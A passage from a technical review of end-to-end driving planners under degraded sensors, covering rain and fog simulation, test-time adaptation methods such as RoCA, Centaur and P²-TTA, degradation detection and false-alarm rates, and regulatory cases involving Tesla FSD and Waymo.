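HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator that turns recordings of real streets into 3D models and renders new camera images wherever the car goes. *MORE* (2026) explains that the simulator moves the car and the surrounding traffic after each plan and then renders the next view, so errors can accumulate.

*GSRAIN* (2026) adds rain to such scenes, using measurements of the size, speed and number of real raindrops, and tests UniAD in two situations. In the first, another vehicle cut in 10 metres ahead while both were moving at 5 metres a second. UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain of 1.2 millimetres an hour, but crashed at 8.5 and 12 millimetres an hour. In the second, UniAD approached a stationary car at 10 metres a second from 40 metres away, and did not hit it in any of the weather conditions tested.

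The paper concludes that rain weakens UniAD's perception of risk. This is plausible but far from proven, because the test had only eight runs. Even in clear weather, the cut-in brought UniAD within 0.11 seconds of a collision, so a tiny change in the first plan could have decided the outcome. With the stationary car, the results don't steadily worsen as rain increases. At 8.5 millimetres an hour, UniAD had its shortest time to collision, but the smallest share of its planned waypoints overlapped the car. Repeating each run many times would show how much of this is chance.

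### How realistic the simulators are

A closed-loop weather test usually simulates both the street and the weather. Planners trained on real images may make errors on a simulated street even in clear weather. *VLG-Drive* reports that the simulator HUGSIM can't faithfully render the side and rear views for all its source recordings, so one planner had to run with only its three front cameras. Comparing each foggy run with a clear run in the same simulator removes part of this problem, but fog may affect a rendered street differently from a real one.

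Simulated weather is another source of error. Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in synthetic fog are a poor guide to scores in real fog. Closed-loop testing does not fix this. *GSRAIN* compares its rainy images with real ones using a standard distance score, where zero is a perfect match. It scores 149, slightly better than the 156 and 158 of two earlier methods. The review *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) finds that simulators often fail to reproduce sensor noise and changing weather, and that only 11.6% of the studies it covers address the gap between simulation and reality.

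Closed-loop tests also need realistic traffic. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise CARLA benchmarks for relying on hand-built traffic situations. They rebuild real intersections and their recorded traffic in CARLA, in varied weather and at different times of day. This makes the road layout and traffic more lifelike, but CARLA still renders the images.

### When stopping counts as failure

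A sensible reaction to bad sensors can also score lower than a dangerous one. A car that loses its view in thick fog and stops safely after a tenth of its route gets a Driving Score of 10 for that route, while a car that drives on, hits another vehicle and reaches the end gets 60.

NAVSIM ranks the two choices in the opposite order. A car that stops gently and makes no progress scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 58 out of 100, while a car that hits another vehicle scores 0. HUGSIM multiplies its score by the share of the route completed so that a stationary car can't score well. That rule makes sense in clear weather, when a planner could otherwise avoid every collision by never moving.

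Bench2Drive's separate comfort score has the opposite bias. *Comfortably Stuck* found that the score mostly measures how long a car stands still (correlation 0.97). A fault that strands a car could therefore raise its comfort score.

A single total score doesn't show whether a planner stopped because it couldn't see or because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Closed-loop tests under sensor corruption should report collisions, unnecessary stops and route completion separately, and include scenes in which the car should stop. *Fail2Drive* already has such scenes, with completely blocked roads, but it doesn't degrade the sensors.

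## Training and adapting models for degraded input

Developers can prepare a planner for degraded sensor data by including such data in its training. They can also have the model update its parameters while driving, which doesn't require knowing in advance what will go wrong.

### Training on corrupted data

The simplest method is to add noise, blur or fog to some training images and keep the human driver's path as the target. This usually helps with the corruptions used in training, but often doesn't help with others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that image classifiers trained on certain synthetic corruptions were mostly robust only to those. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), training on pixel noise helped little with other kinds of corruption and sometimes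 made results worse, though mixing several kinds of noise helped with most of those corruptions.

A test can be unfair even if its corruption was left out of training. According to *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), altered training images help most when they look like the test images, even if the exact corruption is new. A planner trained on one fog filter may therefore do well on a similar filter and still fail in real fog. Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF on more severe faults than it was trained on and on damage with unfamiliar shapes, but they do not claim that these tests establish robustness to real faults.

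Image generators can produce more realistic weather than filters. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained a model to label every pixel in an image, using clear images and synthetic images of fog, rain, snow and night. The model scored 78.6 out of 100 on real images of those conditions.

In *FrozenDrive*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the planner SparseDrive. They trained it on ordinary nuScenes scenes, some of which they converted to night or rain by various methods, and evaluated it on real night and rain recordings. Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, then the detection score out of 100.

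| Added training images | Real night | Real rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 / 6.6 | 0.75 / 31.6 |
| Hand-made filter | 1.24 / 7.4 | 0.76 / 30.8 |
| DriveArena generator | 1.09 / 8.9 | 0.71 / 33.5 |
| MagicDrive-V2 generator | 1.11 / 12.7 | 0.73 / 33.9 |
| FrozenDrive generator | 0.93 / 18.2 | 0.58 / 35.2 |

FrozenDrive's images cut the night error by a third, while the rain filter did not help. The paper reports no collision rates for this test and no scores on ordinary scenes, so it does not show whether the planner became safer or lost accuracy in good conditions. The generator had also apparently trained on real night and rain scenes from nuScenes, so a developer without such recordings might gain less.

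Gains were much smaller for a planner whose data already included some real rain and night driving. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared further training on real videos alone with training on a million generated videos followed by real ones. Adding the generated videos lowered the error over five seconds by 1.8% overall, 1.2% in rain and 3.1% at night. The generated videos had the same mix of weather and times of day as the real ones, so they did not increase the proportion of bad weather.

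When Jeong and colleagues turn a dry scene into a synthetic rainy one, they keep the path that the human drove on the dry road. A planner trained on such pairs may get better at finding the lane in rain, but it also learns to take bends at dry-road speed. Better images can't fix this. To learn to slow down, the planner needs recordings of people driving in real rain, or corrected target paths.

There is little evidence on how much corruption training worsens a planner's performance on clean data. Removing sensors at random during training lowered BEVFusion's clean detection score by more than ten points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but other detectors fared much better. The amount of computation required also matters. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, describes simple filters as helpful on average and requiring little computation, while learned weather models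 can produce more realistic training data.

Open-loop scores may miss the benefit of altering the training images. When Holtz and colleagues trained their planner without its usual camera alterations, its closed-loop driving became much worse, but its open-loop error hardly changed.

### RoCA

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, add a second model that plans by comparing the current scene with stored examples. It has 112 groups of 64 learned scene descriptions, each paired with a path from real driving data. Given the base planner's description of the car's situation, e, RoCA chooses the best-matching group and predicts

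path = w̄ + K(e, B) · K(B, B)⁻¹ · (W − w̄)

B contains the group's stored descriptions, W their paths and w̄ the average path, while K measures how similar two descriptions are. If the scene closely matches one stored example, the prediction is close to that example's path. If it matches none, K(e, B) is near zero and the prediction is close to w̄. This method, called a Gaussian process, also gives a variance, which is larger for less familiar scenes.

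During training, RoCA trains the base planner to match these predictions, giving the most weight to those with low variance. It can later supervise the planner on new images that have no human-driven paths. This adaptation took about five hours on two data-centre processors, so the published results come from offline training rather than frame-by-frame adjustment in the car.

Yasarla and colleagues tested SparseDrive on darkened and blurred nuScenes images. Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, then the collision rate as a percentage.

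| Version of SparseDrive | Low light | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 / 0.145 | 0.729 / 0.369 |
| Adapted using human paths, without RoCA | 0.547 / 0.228 | 0.573 / 0.118 |
| RoCA in the original training only | 0.564 / 0.129 | 0.671 / 0.208 |
| Adapted with RoCA, no human paths | 0.531 / 0.098 | 0.589 / 0.146 |
| Adapted with RoCA and human paths | 0.526 / 0.090 | 0.541 / 0.104 |

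In low light, ordinary supervised adaptation lowered the L2 error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres but raised the collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. That increase is only about five colliding plans in 6,000, so it may be due to chance, and on turns alone the same adaptation slightly lowered the collision rate. Under motion blur, supervised adaptation prevented about 15 collisions, which is less likely to be due to chance.

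Using RoCA only in the original training, without adapting to the degraded images, also reduced the collision rate under blur, from 0.369% to 0.208%. This version adds no computation while driving, and its L2 error on clean data was slightly lower than the original's, at 0.63 metres instead of 0.65.

These figures are not enough to tell how much of the damage remains, because the table of degraded results has no row for clean input. Elsewhere, the paper reports a clean-input error of 0.65 metres, which is higher than the 0.577 metres in low light. Darkness is unlikely to have improved the planner, so the two tests probably used different scoring.

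### Centaur

Test-time adaptation has no human path to learn from, so it needs another signal. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, used the planner's own indecision. Their base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths. Centaur samples 100 of them, sorts these into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each direction. It converts the totals into shares p₁ to p₅ and calculates their entropy:

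H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0.69 when "forward" and "slight left" each have half the total, and 0.33 when one has 90% and the other 10%. Centaur computes a small parameter change that would lower H, averages this change over up to four earlier frames, and applies it once before planning, only to the part of the model that scores paths.

Centaur raised the NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. On 39 difficult scenes in bad weather, the score rose from 35.7 to 60.2, but LTF, an older camera-only planner, scored 62.8 on those scenes without adaptation. In 11 scenes where the car had to yield, Centaur scored lower than Hydra-MDP, 59.3 against 71.6.

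Centaur can't do much about a plan that is confidently wrong, because the entropy it tries to reduce is already low. Sima and colleagues show a case where adaptation did not change such a plan. They had not tested Centaur in closed loop. A close variant took about 312 milliseconds per frame, compared with 244 for Hydra-MDP alone, though some of the extra work could run in parallel.

### P²-TTA step by step

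*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduced P²-TTA. Like Centaur, P²-TTA reduces the model's uncertainty, but in perception instead of planning. It also checks an earlier plan against where the car went.

P²-TTA adjusts only parameters in the network's normalisation layers that scale and shift the features. UniAD has 30,208 of these among its 131.8 million parameters. The paper reports that P²-TTA updates 0.11% of parameters on average, but its counts give about 0.011%.

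For each new frame, the method goes through these steps:

1. It measures the uncertainty of the detection scores.
2. It runs the planner again on the previous frame's data and compares the position planned for the present moment with the car's measured position.
3. It proposes a parameter change that should reduce both the uncertainty and the position error.
4. It limits the size of the change.
5. It keeps the change only if the position error falls.
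6. It plans the car's next path with the resulting parameters.

The joint loss in step 3 is

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ H(qᵢ) + λ · ‖p̂(θ) − p‖²

Here θ are the adjustable parameters, qᵢ is one of N detection scores, and H(qᵢ) is its binary entropy. p̂ is the planned position and p is the measured position. The weight λ is 1 by default. For CoIRL-AD, which has no trained detection output, the method uses only the position term.

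In step 4, each parameter must stay within 0.005 of its own running average. After each frame, the new average is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the current value. If θ̂ is the proposal after this limit, the acceptance rule is

θₜ = θ̂ if ‖p̂(θ̂) − p‖² < ‖p̂(θₜ₋₁) − p‖², and θₜ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the car has moved 5.0 metres in the last half-second, but the model predicted 5.6 metres with its old parameters. The squared error is 0.36. If the model predicts 5.3 metres with the proposed parameters, the error falls to 0.09 and the method accepts them. If it predicts 5.7 metres, the error rises to 0.49 and the method restores the old values. In the nuScenes tests, the parameters return to their original values at the start of each scene.

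### How much the method recovers

Fang and colleagues measure success as the share of the damage undone:

recovery = (E_corrupted − E_adapted) / (E_corrupted − E_clean)

where E is the L2 error or the collision rate. The table gives results for the most severe Gaussian noise on nuScenes. SparseDrive's scores come from a different scoring method.

| Planner | L2 loss recovered | Added collisions recovered | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, adapted |
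|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 34.3% | 31.3% | 1.61% | 4.03% |
| UniAD | 29.5% | 34.8% | 0.29% | 0.72% |
| DistillDrive | 18.2% | 12.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| SparseDrive | 26.5% | 45.5% | 0.30% | 0.85% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.0% | 28.6% | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| CoIRL-AD | 94.8% | 27.3% | 0.18% | 0.23% |
| Average | 36.4% | 30.0% | | |

After adaptation, an average of almost two-thirds of the L2 accuracy loss and 70% of the added collisions remain. Apart from CoIRL-AD, the adapted planners still collide about two and a half to four times as often as on clean images. The average also overstates the typical L2 recovery, because CoIRL-AD had lost only about two centimetres of accuracy and regained nearly all of it. The other five planners recovered an average of 24.7% of their lost L2 accuracy.

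Results for the other corruptions are similar, except that fog shows a higher L2 recovery:

| Corruption | L2 loss recovered | Added collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Position noise and blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame, and 47.2 for UniAD, on data-centre processors. For UniAD under Gaussian noise, however, L2 recovery was zero in the first five frames of a scene, 17% in frames 6 to 10 and 27% in frames 31 to 35. Five frames last 2.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers more than 37 metres. The method is therefore better suited to lasting fog or a dirty lens than to a burst of spray.

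On clean images, adaptation lowered L2 error by an average of 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4% across five planners. In Fang and colleagues' test with changing contrast, it lowered L2 error by 9.6% and collisions by 15.5%.

### What each part contributes

Fang and colleagues tested each half of the loss separately on UniAD under Gaussian noise, with and without stabilisation (the running average, the limit on changes and the acceptance rule). Each cell gives the L2 recovery, then the collision recovery.

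| Loss | Without stabilisation | With stabilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 11.4% / 4.5% | 1.4% / 18.9% |
| Motion check only | 13.6% / 4.5% | 20.2% / −6.3% |
| Both | 13.6% / 21.2% | 29.5% / 34.8% |

With stabilisation, the motion check alone brought the paths closer to the human ones but slightly increased collisions, probably because it contains no information about obstacles. It also covers only the next half second. In that time, a car moving at 10 metres a second travels five metres forward and usually only a few centimetres sideways, so most of the error the check can correct is in the planned speed. The confidence term acts on the detections, which may be why it reduced collisions while barely changing L2 error.

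This explanation fits UniAD, but the evidence for it is weak. The 6.3% worsening is a rise in the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%, which amounts to two or three plans in the validation set. On SparseDrive without stabilisation, the motion check alone removed 24.2% of the added collisions, compared with 18.2% for the confidence term alone.

All three parts of the stabilisation seem to matter for UniAD. Collision recovery fell from 34.8% to 15.2% without the running average and to 4.5% without the limit on changes. Without the acceptance rule, UniAD collided slightly more often than with no adaptation. For ST-P3, however, adding stabilisation to the joint loss improved L2 recovery but left collision recovery almost unchanged.

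The joint loss also improved older adaptation methods, which had used only perception uncertainty. With the joint loss, the best of them eliminated 32.8% of UniAD's added collisions, almost as much as P²-TTA. P²-TTA had a clearer advantage in L2 error, eliminating 29.5% of the increase, compared with 15.8% for the best of the older methods.

### Risks of adapting on the road

Making a model more confident can also reinforce its mistakes. Lowering the entropy of a single detection score pushes it towards 1 if it is above 0.5 and towards 0 if it is below. If fog has reduced a parked car's score to 0.4, the confidence term pushes the score towards 0, which makes the model more likely to treat the lane as empty. The motion check may not detect this error, because the moving vehicle has not yet reached the parked car and its last half-second of driving looks normal.

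Limiting each change does not prevent drift, because the limit moves with the running average. If every accepted update pushed a parameter as far as allowed in the same direction, its average would move by 0.001 per frame. At two updates a second, that adds up to 0.04 over a 20-second scene but 7.2 over an hour, a very large change for a scaling factor that typically starts near 1. Real updates would partly cancel out, but tests that reset the model every 20 seconds cannot measure how far it would drift on a long drive.

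A more basic problem is that the check scores a plan by how closely it matches the path already driven. In the nuScenes tests, a human drove that path, so every frame gives the model a new example of good driving. On a real car, the model's own plan would determine the path. If mud on the lens makes the planner steer slightly left and the controller follows the plan, the car ends up where the plan put it. The difference between plan and path is then close to zero, so the check does not detect the steering error.

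The nuScenes recoveries may therefore overstate what the method would achieve when the model is driving. The Bench2Drive results are more relevant because the model drove the car in those tests, but they cover only ten routes, and most of the gains are no larger than the expected variation between runs.

The check also depends on accurate positioning. In the tests with position noise and blur, the noise affected both UniAD's input and the measured motion used for adaptation. UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost L2 accuracy with typical errors of one metre and two degrees, 3.9% with two metres and five degrees, and none with four metres and ten degrees.

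A model that changes on the road is harder to certify because the version that drives is no longer exactly the one engineers tested. Two identical cars that leave the factory with the same model could respond differently to the same junction after different trips. To reconstruct a crash, investigators would need the parameters in use at that moment. Storing them is feasible, since UniAD's 30,208 adjustable values take up only about 120 kilobytes at four bytes each. It is much harder to prove that the model is safe with every combination of values it might reach. A fixed limit on how far the values can move from the originals would at least define the range to test, but P²-TTA has no such limit.

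Adapting the model before it drives avoids some of these problems. *RoboDriveVLM* adapts its model before the evaluation, so engineers could test the adapted model and then leave it unchanged. But they would need samples of the corruption in advance, which they would not have for an unfamiliar fault on the road.

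## Detecting degradation and deciding when to stop driving

Even after adaptation, most planners in Fang and colleagues' noise test still collided at least twice as often as they did on clean images. A car therefore also needs to recognise when its sensors are too degraded for safe driving, and to have a safe fallback.

### From a bad image to a safe stop

The car has to detect that its input has degraded and determine whether its plan is still good enough. If not, it has to slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. All of this takes time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 questions to Tesla, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage.

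Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second enters fog that limits visibility to 100 metres. The system takes two seconds to recognise the fog and half a second to alert the driver, who needs another 2.5 seconds to take over. The car covers 150 metres before the driver brakes and another 75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The total of 225 metres is more than twice the distance at which a stopped lorry would become visible. A system that braked by itself half a second after the lorry appeared would stop the car in 90 metres.

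The example suggests a simple check on any plan, which is whether the car can stop within the distance it can see. The check doesn't depend on the planner's confidence, but it needs a good estimate of that distance.

When an automated car can't or shouldn't continue and no driver takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, coming to a stable stop in the safest place it can reach. Stopping in the lane is simplest, but in fog the next vehicle may hit the car. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer, provided the car can find it.

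Stopping also needs a longer plan than many of these models produce. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, takes five seconds and 37.5 metres to stop. If the cameras fail completely, a three-second path planned from the last good image does not cover the final two seconds. One precaution is to keep a full stopping path ready and update it for as long as the sensors work.

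The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, for example city streets with at least 200 metres of visibility. With a driver-assistance system, the driver has to notice when conditions fall outside this domain. A driverless car has to detect this itself, so a visibility limit is of little use unless the car can measure visibility.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a component failing. For example, a camera blinded by low sun is working as designed, but the car may miss a pedestrian. Low sun is then what the standard calls a triggering condition. Under the standard, developers should look for these conditions, improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new ones once the cars are on the road. A camera that has failed falls mainly under a different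 standard, ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults. ISO 21448 sets no general limit on missed or false alarms, so developers have to justify their own.

### Checks for a blocked or dirty sensor

When a car moves, the scene moves across the image but dirt on the lens stays in the same place. Software can therefore flag a patch of the image that hardly changes for several seconds while the wheels are turning. It can also detect a frozen camera. Sensor noise makes every live frame slightly different, so a run of identical frames means the camera has stopped updating.

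Such a check can miss a thin film of water, because the blurred image behind it still changes. It can also raise a false alarm over a clear sky or a plain tunnel wall. It doesn't help with fog, which isn't on the lens, so a developer needs a measure of contrast or a classifier trained on foggy images for that. Sensor reliability maps like VG-SAF's go further by marking which parts of an image are damaged.

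A vehicle can deal with some visibility problems without stopping. In its letter, NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the vehicle can't clear, and notes that wipers may be enough for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and exposure settings for some bright light.

Tesla states in its owner's manual, under *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded, and that self-driving features may then be unavailable.

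### Disagreement between sensors

If the lidar detects a stationary object 40 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, but it is a reason to slow down.

Comparing sensors with each other detects degradation best when they fail independently. Suppose that in light fog the cameras and the lidar each miss 5% of vehicles. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same vehicle only 0.25% of the time, and in another 9.5% of cases they disagree and the car gets a warning. But if the fog hides the same vehicles from both, the car misses 5% of them and gets no warning. Heavy snow can cause this kind of failure.

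When a car compares its sensors to detect degradation, radar reflections, calibration drift and small delays between sensors can cause false alarms. A camera-only car can still compare cameras whose views overlap, or compare the motion in its images with its wheel speed. But fog can degrade all its cameras at once, so comparing them with each other may not reveal the problem.

An end-to-end model that combines its sensor data early may have no separate camera and lidar results to compare. *RoboDriveVLM* plans once from lidar alone and once from cameras alone to adapt itself. The gap between two such planned paths could also be used to detect degradation, though this would require running the model more than once.

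### Uncertainty inside the model

A model can also estimate how uncertain its own perception is. *UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such estimates to existing planners. The model represents each road user by its four corners and centre, and each map line by a series of points. For each point, it predicts a position and a spread, which measures the uncertainty in that position, separately for the forward and sideways directions. It learns the spread much as VG-SAF learns the uncertainty of its path, from a loss that penalises spreads that are too small or too large for the actual error.

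The planner receives these spreads along with the object and map queries. A gate also uses them to decide how much weight to give to stored information, which is either features from earlier frames or the car's recent motion, depending on the planner. On clean nuScenes images, Gao and colleagues added the parts to SparseDrive one at a time:

| Version | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
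| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| With uncertainty for map lines | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| With uncertainty for road users | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| With both | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| With both and the gate | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Uncertainty about road users accounts for the whole improvement in L2 error. The collision rates differ by only one or two plans in 6,000, too few to conclude that the full version is safer or that the road-user version is more dangerous.

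UniUncer raised DiffusionDrive's overall score from 25.9 to 28.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, a harder test in which the planner plans again from rendered images. Most of the gain came from the gate. The score on the original recordings fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.1, while the score on the rendered views rose from 39.6 to 43.4. Gao and colleagues attribute this to visual flaws in the rendered scenes, which confuse perception and make uncertainty estimates more useful. The result is encouraging for degraded sensors, but they did not test fog, snow or a dirty lens. Adding UniUncer slowed SparseDrive from 6.6 to 6.1 frames a second.

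*SUPER-AD* estimates uncertainty for every cell of a map seen from above. For each cell, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each class, such as road or pavement. It draws samples from this range and averages them into a probability p that the cell is drivable. It then calculates

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is the binary entropy of p, scaled so that its maximum is 1. A cell with p = 0.95 gets an S of 0.82, and one with p = 0.7 gets only 0.52. Each candidate path takes the score of its worst cell, so one doubtful patch counts against the whole path.

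In a set of difficult and safety-critical NAVSIM scenes, this uncertainty raised the camera-only planner's score from 66.6 to 69.2. A separate rule that encourages lane-keeping brought it to 69.7, compared with 66.2 for DiffusionDrive with cameras and lidar. Over the full test the lead over DiffusionDrive was only 0.3 points. (These scores are not comparable with UniUncer's, which combine two stages of planning.)

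SUPER-AD uses its scores to choose between paths, which may not be enough to make the car stop. If only the distant road is doubtful, a slower path stays within the clear area and gets a better score. But if thick fog gives every cell an S of about 0.5, all the candidates get the same score, and the planner picks the path it would have picked without the scores. To use the map to trigger a stop, a developer would have to add a rule such as "stop if no path scores above 0.6".

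Both methods mainly estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and ambiguity in the data. They do not directly measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of experience with a situation. In a kind of fog that was absent from training, the network's uncertainty estimate is also based on unfamiliar input and may be far too low, which would lead to a missed alarm. False alarms are likely too, because some uncertainty is normal in clear weather. In Gao and colleagues' examples, uncertainty is higher for the hidden side of a vehicle than for the visible side.

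Neither paper reports missed-alarm or false-alarm rates. They show that uncertainty can improve a plan, but not that it can be used to decide when a car should stop. Changes in a language-based model's explanations might also serve as an alarm, but no one has tested a version that works without a clean copy of the image.

### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

A detector that checks the images ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly reports degradation in 0.1% of checks on clear images, it produces 36 false reports an hour. To average one false report in ten hours, it can be wrong only once in 360,000 checks.

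Developers can make the system wait for several reports of degradation in a row before acting. Waiting for ten reports takes a second, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres in that time. The wait also prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because low sun or a plain wall can cause false reports for longer than a second.

Even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones if bad visibility is rare. Suppose a car drives for 100 hours, one of them in dense fog, and its detector classifies visibility once a minute. If the detector flags 90% of the foggy minutes and 1% of the clear ones, it raises 54 correct alarms and about 59 false ones. It also misses six foggy minutes, and at 25 metres a second the car travels 1.5 kilometres in each.

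The right threshold therefore depends on what the alarm makes the car do. A car can ease off the accelerator on weak evidence because this does little harm, but it needs much stronger evidence to stop on a motorway.

Tesla's changes to its alerts show the pressure to reduce nuisance warnings. *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, reports that earlier software could give several "degraded" warnings in quick succession, with sounds that were more distracting than helpful. Tesla replaced them with a message that shows which camera has a limited view. NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking had led the system to miss more real cases.

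Unnecessary braking has itself prompted a regulatory investigation. NHTSA opened one in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA's largest case about degraded visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and needs constant supervision. The agency opened it on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

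On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It published two documents, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related.

NHTSA's description of the problem has also narrowed, from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver in 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

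Tesla developed its degradation detector when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The nine crashes don't establish a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help relate the number of crashes to the distance driven.

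NHTSA is concerned about the cameras' loss of visibility, the detector and the warnings. It has not attributed the crashes to FSD's use of an end-to-end model. The dispute over camera-only cars is also relevant. In its July letter, NHTSA requested material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

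NHTSA also asked in the letter how many of the detector's training images show fog, glare or dust, what threshold triggers the detector, and how many correct, false and missed detections it produces. Those figures would provide information missing from the research papers.

Tesla states in its manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that low visibility "can significantly degrade performance" and that the driver must be ready to take over at all times. It also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", removes the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA noted this statement but did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update to the detector or which cars had it.

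Tesla's public messages have been less cautious than its manual. NHTSA asked the company whether several of them were accurate, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also asked about Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such messages has less reason to watch for fog, so a late warning leaves little time to react. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they had to intervene.

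Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and efforts to reduce false alarms. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains that if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one.

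### How Waymo handles bad weather

A driverless taxi can't hand over to a driver, so its operator has to decide when the service should stop. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo says its cars drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is working on driving in snow. A Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause operations in weather beyond the scope of its technology. In the same article, Eran Ofir, head of the driving-software company Imagry, warned that Waymo would meet conditions it had not faced in the western US, such as black ice and low winter sun that can blind cameras.

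According to Gizmodo, Waymo also says its cars recognise snow, slush and ice, adjust their driving, and share their measurements with the rest of the fleet in the city. A car could then receive a warning about a foggy or icy road before its own sensors detect the fog or ice. All of these are company statements, not independent test results.

Waymo can also stop many cars at once. During a power cut in December 2025, it paused service in the affected area and had its cars pull over and park, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to congestion or blocking emergency vehicles.

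A failure at a later stage occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road at reduced speed, as Transport Topics (2026) reports. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt. Waymo temporarily suspended service in the city and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes a defect that may cause the car to slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane on a higher-speed road that it may be unable to cross. Better detection alone would not fix this, because the car can detect the water and still respond wrongly. Waymo first restricted its cars' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur. It said it was also working on further software safeguards and refining its operations during intense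 rain.
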